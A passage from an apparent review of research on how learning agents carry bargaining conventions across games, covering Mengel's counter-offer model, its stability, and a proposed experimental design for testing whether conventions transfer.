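Mengel applies this to two bargaining games, the ordinary ultimatum game and the version with counter-offers that Garrido-Merchán analysed, in which each refusal multiplies the pie's value by $\delta$. Let $f$ be the fraction of games that allow counter-offers and $\sigma$ the share that a proposer keeps. A responder that doesn't distinguish the games expects $f\delta\sigma$ from refusing, because only a fraction $f$ of its refusals lead to a counter-offer. The proposer must offer that much, so $1-\sigma = f\delta\sigma$ and

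$$\sigma = \frac{1}{1+\delta f}.$$

With $\delta = 0.9$, the responder gets the following share in both games.

| Games that allow counter-offers | Responder's share |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 75% | 40% |
| All | 47% |

Responders therefore get a substantial share even in ultimatum games. Gale and colleagues suggested that people bring habits from everyday bargaining into the laboratory, and this result makes their suggestion precise. If about three quarters of everyday dealings allow counter-offers, the formula predicts offers of 40 per cent, at the lower end of what people typically offer.

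The arrangement is stable because neither side gains by telling the games apart on its own. A proposer that recognised an ultimatum game might want to keep more, but the responder would still refuse. A responder that recognised one could lower its threshold, but it would gain nothing, since it already accepts the usual offer. Even a tiny cost of distinguishing the games is then enough to stop both from doing so. (Other outcomes can also be stable if the cost is small.)

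Using one rule for all games raises responders' share in games without counter-offers but lowers it in games that allow them, making those games less fair. If half the games allow counter-offers, responders get 31 per cent in both kinds, although they would get 47 per cent in games with counter-offers if both players treated the two kinds separately.

Using one rule for several games can also destroy a convention. Mengel gives an example with three games. In the first, two players get 2 each if they choose the same action and 1 each if they don't. In the second, they get 2 each if they choose different actions and 1 each otherwise. In the third, one player wants to match and the other doesn't, so both do best to choose at random. If neither of the first two games makes up more than half of all games, the players come to treat all three as the same and choose at random in all of them. They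 then average 1.5 each in the first game, where a simple convention would have given them 2.

According to *Learning across games* (2012), the published version of the paper, other games can undermine such conventions even if players end up distinguishing all the games. Mengel also shows that players learn to distinguish all games if doing so takes little enough effort and no two games have equilibrium actions in common. Division games rarely meet the second condition, because almost any split can be an equilibrium in each of them, so they are especially likely to influence one another.

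In models published by the political scientists Jenna Bednar and Scott Page in 2007, agents with limited mental capacity play several games at once and can carry behaviour from one into another, even where a different behaviour would earn a higher payoff. Two populations can therefore behave differently in the same game because the other games they play differ. An observer who saw only the shared game might attribute the difference to culture or values.

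### How to test whether a convention transfers

In Zollman's and Mengel's models, agents face several games while they are learning, so the models don't test whether an established convention carries over to a new game. To test that, researchers would have to train agents on one division game and then place them in another. Training new agents for each set of payoffs isn't enough. For example, Zheng and colleagues varied the low offer in the ultimatum game and learned how often agents become fair under each set of payoffs, but not what agents that had already become fair would do if the payoffs changed.

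The contests don't answer the question either. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) assumes that agents already know the physical game and tests only how they deal with unfamiliar partners. The language-model contest changed the setting, the number of players and the partners together, so a low score could be due to any of these.

Some evidence comes from people and language models. In the road experiment by Helbing and colleagues, pairs of people who had learned to alternate could soon do so in groups of four. Alternating among four requires a different sequence of moves, so they had carried over a general idea. Most of Bin Tareaf's language models, by contrast, failed to adjust their thresholds correctly when he changed the payoff for refusing.

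For reinforcement learners, a sound test would start with many separately trained pairs, some of which have learned to split equally and some unequally. Researchers would then change one thing at a time, such as the size of the pie, what each agent gets without a deal or the number of agents. The old demands should fail in at least one new game, and in another they should succeed but waste part of the pie. Otherwise, an agent that repeats its old demand could appear to understand the new game.

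The agents should first play the new game without further learning, to show what they carried over. Then they should start learning again and be compared with untrained agents learning the same game. If pairs that used to split equally return to an equal split more often than the untrained agents reach one, their earlier experience has made them fairer. If they only reach an agreement sooner, it has helped them coordinate.

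Each agent should also play the new game with its old partner and with a stranger from another pair. Two agents that have both learned "take 5 coins" would still make compatible claims in a game with 20 coins, but they would leave half the coins unclaimed. Two agents that have learned different rules might each do well with their old partners and fail only with each other. The researchers would need to report every agent's payoff as well as the total, because a pair's total is the same whether the agents get 10 coins each or one gets 19 and the other gets 1.
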